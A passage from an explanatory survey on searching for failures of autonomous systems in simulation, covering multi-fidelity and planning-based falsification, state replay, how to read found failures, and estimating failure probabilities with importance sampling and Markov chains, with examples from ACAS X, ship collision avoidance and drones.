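| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, new network | Expensive steps, with earlier network | Expensive steps, direct search |
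| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter on the sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Simple sensor model instead of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm needed 5 to 44 per cent as many high-fidelity simulation steps as the direct search. These percentages leave out the low-fidelity steps, which can take more time than the method saves. In the test without a filter, the method takes less time overall only if a low-fidelity step takes less than 23 per cent as long as a high-fidelity one, or 38 per cent with the earlier network. In the lidar test, it would save time even if both simulators were equally fast.

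Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer give a single value for each method and do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. They note that searches starting with the earlier network sometimes found no failure when searches with a new network did. They suspect that the earlier network had already settled on very small variations and therefore explored too little. They advise trying the earlier network first and starting again with a new one if that finds no failure.

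The final test used DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator from the chip company NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, the backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, the steps run in the faster simulator would have taken 27 days in DriveSim. The tested driving software was still the simple model from the other crosswalk tests, and the test did not include a direct search in DriveSim for comparison.

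The search also has no example to start from when the low-fidelity simulator cannot reproduce a failure, such as one caused by reflections that only the detailed sensor model represents. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer accept this limitation because they want one likely and instructive failure, not an estimate of the total risk.

### Critical states

People can often recognise danger before a collision, so their judgement can give the agent feedback earlier in a long episode. Du and Driggs-Campbell used a classifier trained on such judgements in their motorway test. When the classifier's repeated predictions for a state differ, the reward depends more on the distance to the car ahead.

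They also tried to identify critical states without human labels. They counted a state as critical if the tested software estimated that the best action was much better than the average one. A car following another at a safe distance, with traffic on both sides, meets this definition because it has only one good action, even though it isn't in danger. A state where a crash is unavoidable doesn't meet it, because all actions are about equally bad. Rewarding states that met the definition only slightly increased the share of unsafe driving in the failures.

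In both versions, episodes begin at the usual initial state, so the agent has to produce the dangerous situation itself. Testers could instead start episodes from states that experts consider critical, which would leave a much shorter sequence to search. The resulting path would omit the steps leading to that state, and its likelihood wouldn't include the chance of getting there. To report a complete failure, testers would have to find a likely path from the normal start to the critical state, or extend the failure path backwards to that start.

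### Falsification as planning

The rapidly-exploring random tree, a common method in robot motion planning, offers another way to search long paths. It picks a random target state, finds the nearest state in its tree and extends the tree from there towards the target. In falsification, the tree consists of simulator states, and each extension applies a disturbance for a short time. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, this method needs no reward to spread the tree across the state space. Lee and colleagues object that it requires access to the state and a meaningful distance between states, which is hard to define if a state combines, say, altitudes, speeds and pending advisories.

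Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026), plan over whole environments instead of individual disturbances. Each node in their search tree contains an environment, such as a track with obstacles, and the system's complete path through it. To extend the tree, the search moves some of the obstacles and simulates the system again.

If an obstacle moves near the end of the track, the car behaves exactly as before until its sensors detect the change. The search therefore restores the state at that moment and simulates only the rest of the path. This saves more simulation time on long paths, where a local change can leave a long initial stretch unaffected.

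Elimelech and colleagues tested a simulated car with a neural network controller on winding tracks with three obstacles. They ran each method 20 times on each track and measured the average number of control steps they had to simulate before the car failed. The table shows five of their eight methods:

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random environments | 3,009 | 11,564 | 21,726 |
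| Genetic algorithm | 3,457 | 12,586 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 2,199 | 7,901 | 14,411 |
| Planning, always from the path closest to failure | 2,509 | 5,503 | 10,372 |
| Planning, with some exploration | 1,766 | 4,703 | 7,518 |

The genetic algorithm combines and alters promising environments, while Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose which one to try next. Planning with some exploration needed 59 per cent as many steps as testing random environments on the short track, 41 per cent on the medium one and 35 per cent on the long one. Most of this saving came from testing fewer environments, and the rest came from shorter simulations, which took about 25 per cent fewer steps per environment on the long track.

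Searching over obstacle positions avoids one of the main difficulties of long episodes. An agent that sets six numbers per step has to choose 300 numbers in a 50-step episode and 600 in a 100-step episode. Placing three obstacles takes six numbers however long the track is, although a longer track has more places to put them.

Elimelech and colleagues look for any failure, without ranking failures by likelihood. Their obstacles don't move during an episode, so their test doesn't cover a pedestrian who suddenly turns round, although an environment could include movements planned in advance. None of the eight methods was Monte Carlo tree search or deep reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how either would have performed. Elimelech and colleagues also caution that planning won't always be the best method.

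### Saving, restoring and replaying states

Methods that explore from the middle of an episode need a way to return the simulator to that point. Some simulators can save their complete state and restore it later, while others can only replay the disturbances from the beginning.

| Method | How it reaches the middle of an episode | What the simulator must support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search over seeds | runs through the chosen seeds from the start | reset, exact replay |
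| Deep reinforcement learning | simulates every episode from the start | reset, and usually access to some of the state |
| Go-Explore, as adapted for stress testing | replays stored disturbances | reset, exact replay |
| Backward algorithm | restores a state or replays disturbances | either of these |
| Planning over disturbances | restores a state from the tree | saving, restoring and reading states |
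| Planning over environments | restores the state before a change takes effect | saving and restoring states, changing the environment |

Replay works with closed software such as the ACAS X library, but it removes much of the advantage of starting late in an episode. To try a new ten-step ending to a 100-step episode, a simulator that restores states runs ten steps, while one that replays runs 100. At DriveSim's speed of about 9 seconds per step, that takes about a minute and a half with restored states and 15 minutes with replay.

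A saved state has to contain everything that affects the future, including the state of any random number generator that the agent doesn't control. Testers can check this by saving a state halfway through an episode, finishing the episode, and then restoring the state and applying the same disturbances again. The two endings should be identical.

When the same steps can produce slightly different results each time a simulator runs them, restoring a saved state keeps those differences from building up before the search continues from that state. Differences can still arise afterward, so a failure found by linking restored segments may not recur when the whole path is run from the start. Testers should therefore replay every such failure from the initial state before reporting it.

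## What a found failure, or a run without one, shows

If replaying the same disturbances from the same initial state reproduces a failure, this proves that the simulated system can fail in those conditions, no matter how many other episodes succeed. It doesn't prove that the real system would fail in the same conditions, or show how often failures happen.

### Is it the most likely failure?

A search returns the best path it has tried. In the boat example, pushes of 1, 2 and 2 cause a failure, but not the most likely one. The most likely failure is therefore at least as likely as the one found, and the two are equally likely only if the search has converged.

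Testers can check for convergence by repeating the search with different random numbers and with a different method. In the crosswalk test with two pedestrians, the neural network found a collision that was much more likely than the one tree search found, so the tree search had not converged. Agreement between several runs suggests convergence, but they may all have stopped at the same local optimum. Koren and colleagues name this risk as a weakness of adaptive stress testing, along with its need for accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

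### Does the most likely failure bound the risk?

Koren and colleagues give two reasons for finding the most likely failure: it can reveal a weakness that engineers can fix, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of each other failure.

If the search has converged, the bound is correct for each path, but it doesn't cover the sum of their probabilities. A million paths with a probability of 1 in a billion each add up to 1 in 1,000. To bound the total, testers would have to multiply the highest path probability by the number of failing paths, which they don't know. They could safely use the number of all paths instead, but the result would be too high to be useful. With two possibilities at each of 50 steps and a highest path probability of 1 in a billion, the bound would be about 1.1 million, when a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

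With continuous disturbances, the search produces a probability density for a path, not a probability, and the density depends on the unit of measurement. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 · 10⁻¹⁸ for one near mid-air collision and call such figures an unnormalised measure of likelihood. The number doesn't mean that the encounter happens once in 10¹⁷ flights.

For normally distributed disturbances, the best failure does give a valid bound, but the bound weakens quickly with length. If every failure needs a sum of squared pushes of at least b, the boat can't fail more often than random pushes reach b. Hand calculations for the boat give these values:

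| Time limit | Smallest sum of squares for a failure | Bound on the failure probability | Actual failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 9.00 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 steps | 6.86 | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| 50 steps | 6.75 | almost 100% | about a third |

Over 50 steps, the squares of the random pushes sum to 50 on average, far above 6.75, so almost every ordinary episode has a lower density than the most likely failure. When the boat fails by chance, the failure usually comes among many ordinary waves, and the path looks much less tidy than the one a perfect search would return.

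### When a search finds nothing

In the ACAS X tests, 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches ended without a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues point out that in such cases, either no failure is reachable from the starting state or the search did not find one.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* gives examples of both. The system under test is the collision avoidance program of a simulated ship. Separate programs, connected only through their inputs and outputs, simulate the engine, the rudder, the autopilot and other parts. When the collision avoidance program detects a threat, it orders half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. It responds to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about in advance.

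The disturbances are the routes of two other ships. Whenever one of these ships comes within 300 metres of its next waypoint, the agent can set a new waypoint by choosing an angle of up to 30 degrees and a distance. Each ship can get up to five new waypoints, so the agent makes at most ten decisions per episode. The episode ends in a failure if the tested ship hits another ship or stays too far off its route for too long. It ends without a failure if the tested ship reaches its destination or the other two ships collide with each other.

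The researchers trained three kinds of agent on 100 traffic situations, five times each, and counted the collisions each agent caused in those same situations. Two kinds used PPO, one with a memory of earlier observations. The third used soft actor-critic, which also rewards the agent for varying its actions.

| Agent | Average collisions in 100 situations | Range over five runs | Average training time |
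| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with memory | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 days |

The agent with memory gave more consistent results, but its lead of 1.6 collisions over ordinary PPO is too small to be convincing with five runs each.

In situation 77, where the tested ship was much faster than the other two, the soft actor-critic agent found a collision that both PPO agents missed, although it was the least successful agent overall. It sent one ship off at a much larger angle and then turned it sharply. No agent caused a collision in situation 89. The researchers explain that one ship started too far away for its speed and the other was too slow to intercept. Unlike an unsuccessful search, a physical argument like this can show that a failure is unreachable.

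A drop in the number of failures found also does not prove that a system has become safer. When the researchers changed the avoidance turn from starboard to port and ran a trained agent again, it caused 19 collisions instead of 68. They then trained it for another 10 million steps, using each version of the program in about half of the episodes, and it caused 55. Most of the initial drop came from the agent's lack of practice against the port turn.

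These collisions aren't necessarily the most likely ones in real traffic. The reward discourages abrupt course changes according to a normal distribution the researchers chose, and also favours ships that steer towards an interception. The researchers compared the three agents with one another but not with random waypoints, so the counts don't show how much the learning contributed. All the tests took place in simulation.

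To estimate how often a search misses failures, testers can plant known faults in the system and count how many the search finds. Suppose it finds nine out of ten, and the testers initially put the chance of a real fault at 50 per cent. After a search that finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. This calculation assumes that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

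### Failure-free random episodes

Random sampling supports a firmer conclusion, because it produces each kind of episode as often as the disturbance model predicts. If the failure probability were 0.3 per cent per episode, the chance of 1,000 independent episodes all succeeding would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure probability would make it smaller. So 1,000 episodes without a failure give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 0.3 per cent on the failure probability.

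For n failure-free episodes, the bound is roughly 3/n. Testers therefore need about 3 million episodes without a failure to show that a system fails in fewer than one episode in a million.

The bound applies only to episodes of the same length as those tested, with starts and disturbances drawn in the same way. Episodes that stopped after 50 steps give no bound for 500 steps unless the testers assume something about how the risk changes after step 50.

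A thousand failure-free episodes from a search agent don't support any such bound, because the agent chose the disturbances. For example, an agent that had settled on a push of 1.5 at every step could run the boat a million times without a failure, even though a third of random episodes fail.

### From found failures to a probability

A high failure rate in an agent's episodes doesn't mean that the system is dangerous either. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, trained an agent against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. The agent caused a failure in 97 per cent of its episodes. That figure measures the agent's skill at causing failures, not how often they would happen in normal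 operation.

Importance sampling can recover the real failure probability from episodes in which failures are artificially common. Testers draw the disturbances from a second distribution q, which produces many failures, and give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated P_fail = average of 1{failure} · p(**x**)/q(**x**)

As before, p is the disturbance model, **x** is the sequence of disturbances, and 1{failure} is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If q produces a failure path 90 times as often as p does, each occurrence counts as 1/90 of a failure.

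Suppose that testers want to estimate the probability that the boat's first move takes it to 3 or higher, which is 0.135 per cent. Ordinary sampling needs about 74,000 episodes for a standard error of 10 per cent of that value. If the testers draw the push from a normal distribution centred on 3 instead of 0, half of the episodes fail, and about 340 give the same standard error.

The best possible q samples only failing paths, in proportion to their likelihood under p. Every episode would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one episode would give the exact answer. But testers would already need to know the failure probability to write down this q, so they have to approximate q instead.

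Longer episodes magnify errors in the approximation, because the weight of a path is a product with one factor per step. As an idealised case, suppose that the best distribution and the approximation are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, but their averages differ by 0.5 at every step. The number of episodes needed for a 10 per cent standard error then grows exponentially:

| Steps per episode | Episodes needed |
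| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 1,100 |
| 50 | about 27 million |
| 100 | about 7 trillion |

In practice, a few failures with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Until one of them is sampled, the estimate is too low and looks more precise than it is.

Lipkis and Agogino built q from a trained stress-testing agent. They drew some disturbances from the ordinary model and the rest from a version of it shifted so that its average matched the agent's choice. They tested this on a simple runway example with a known failure probability of 4.0 · 10⁻¹³. Using 10 million samples, they estimated the probability at 3.3 · 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 · 10⁻¹³. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 2.5 trillion episodes, on average, to produce one failure.

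### A Markov chain that starts at a failure

In their 2025 paper, Lipkis and Agogino replace importance sampling with a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. Here each item is a complete failing path. The chain starts from a failure found by adaptive stress testing and repeats these steps:

1. Add a random change to every disturbance in the current path.
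2. Run the simulator with the new disturbances. If the system doesn't fail, keep the old path.
3. If the system fails and the new path is at least as likely as the old one, move to the new path.
4. If the system fails but the new path is less likely, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.

For example, the boat's chain might start at pushes of 1, 2 and 2, with 0.8, 1.5 and 2.1 as the next proposal. The new pushes take the boat to 3.05, so it still fails, and they are more likely, so the chain moves to them. If the first path is later proposed again, the chain accepts it with a probability of 43 per cent. In the long run, the chain visits failing paths in proportion to their likelihood. The calculation doesn't require the overall failure probability, because it uses only the ratio of two paths' likelihoods.

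A chain that starts at an improbable failure can take a long time to reach more typical ones. Lipkis and Agogino argue that starting from the most likely failure avoids this delay. That is reasonable for short episodes, but over 50 steps the most likely failure is also far from typical, as the boat's sums of squares show. The chain would still need time to move away from it.

The size of the changes is another obstacle in long episodes. Lipkis and Agogino draw the changes from the disturbance model. If the disturbances are independent and normal, and ignoring the requirement that the system still fails, a chain would accept about 31 per cent of such changes to a path with five disturbances, but only about 0.09 per cent with 50. It would accept smaller changes more often, but would take longer to reach a different kind of failure.

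The chain shows what failures look like, but the failing paths alone don't reveal how rare failures are. To estimate this, Lipkis and Agogino create a gradual transition from all paths to failing paths only. They multiply the likelihood of each path by

exp(β · d / ln θ)

where d is the smallest miss distance in the episode, β is a scaling constant, and θ runs from 0 to 1. A failing path has d = 0 and always keeps its full weight. For a path with β · d = 1, the factor is 0.80 at θ = 0.01, 0.24 at θ = 0.5 and 0.00008 at θ = 0.9. The total weight of all paths therefore falls from 1 to the failure probability as θ rises. The average miss distance at each θ determines how fast the logarithm of the total falls, and a Markov chain can measure that average. Adding up the decrease over the whole range gives

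ln P_fail = −E[β · d / (θ · (ln θ)²)]

where E is the average over random values of θ and the paths that the chain visits at each value.

The first example is a drone that can no longer control its altitude. At each of five steps, the altitude changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the drone fails if it sinks more than 15 metres. The exact failure probability is 9.9 · 10⁻¹². Tree search over seeds ran for 100,000 episodes to find a starting path, and the estimation then used 10 million more. The estimate was 8.6 · 10⁻¹², with a standard error of a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

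These figures don't show that the new method is more precise than importance sampling. In the runway example, importance sampling had a relative standard error of 42 per cent with the same number of samples. The two examples differ, and importance sampling's error estimate may be too low, so only a test of both methods on the same problem could show which is more precise.

The new method's error estimate also has problems. Over 1,000 repetitions, the results averaged about 0.7 standard errors too high. This is probably partly because every chain starts at a failure, where the miss distance is zero, so its early samples make the average miss distance too small. The term inside the average also grows so fast near θ = 0 that its theoretical variance is infinite. Lipkis and Agogino use the usual confidence interval, which assumes a finite variance. They plan further work on the bias and on how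 the estimate converges.

In the second example, the system has a fault. A hovering drone should stay near the centre of a square while random disturbances push it around. Its controller corrects only the larger of two position errors, sideways or lengthwise, and is supposed to do nothing when the drone is close to the centre. Because of a sign error, it also does nothing when the two position errors are almost equal, so the drone can drift out along a diagonal uncorrected. Tests that push the drone in only one direction at a time, sideways or lengthwise, could miss this fault.

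A PPO agent learned to use the diagonals in about 10,000 episodes, and the Markov chain then generated many more failures of this kind in 10 million trials. The search proved that the fault can cause a failure and showed where. A random simulation of equal size produced no failures. Lipkis and Agogino don't estimate the failure probability here, but by the 3/n rule, 10 million failure-free episodes put an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on it under the disturbance model.

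### Errors in the disturbance model and the simulator

Very small failure probabilities depend heavily on the disturbance model. In the sinking-drone example, raising the standard deviation of the altitude changes from 1 metre to 1.1 metres makes a failure about 55 times as likely. Few testers know the spread of real disturbances to within 10 per cent, especially for extreme values, which rarely appear in their data.

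The most likely path in that example is still a drop of 3 metres at every step. A search result can therefore still hold despite an error that makes a probability estimate useless. Similarly, Lipkis and Agogino note that testers using their method can restart the Markov chain from the failures they already have if the assumed strength of the disturbances changes.

But if failures have different causes, an error in the model can change which one ranks first. Suppose one failure requires a wave of 3 standard deviations and another requires a sensor error of 3.5. Their log densities relative to the peak are −4.5 and −6.1, so the search returns the wave failure. If the sensor's real standard deviation is 25 per cent larger than the model assumes, the same sensor error is only 2.8 standard deviations, and its log density is −3.9. The sensor failure is then more likely, and engineers who trusted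 the original ranking would work on the wrong problem first.

The simulator can also leave out something that prevents real failures. In some ACAS X failures, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Lee and colleagues explain that such manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, and the simulator doesn't model how this warning affects them. Making ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent these cases would give pilots more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flights.

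A simulator can also prevent a search from finding failures. The ACAS X search used a simulator with noiseless sensors and pilots who always followed advisories, so it could not have found a failure that required a noisy reading or a pilot who ignored an advisory, however long it ran.

One failure from the three-aircraft tests matched a problem that the ACAS X developers already knew about. ACAS X exchanges coordination messages between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In this encounter, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they came closer without gaining any vertical separation. Lee and colleagues learned from the developers that this was a problem with coordination in pairs, and that both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were addressing it.

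The search had therefore found a genuine weakness in the prototype's coordination logic, which the simulator ran as compiled code. A sudden dive by a simulated pilot needs separate evidence that a real pilot might do the same, such as flight records or tests with real pilots in a flight simulator.
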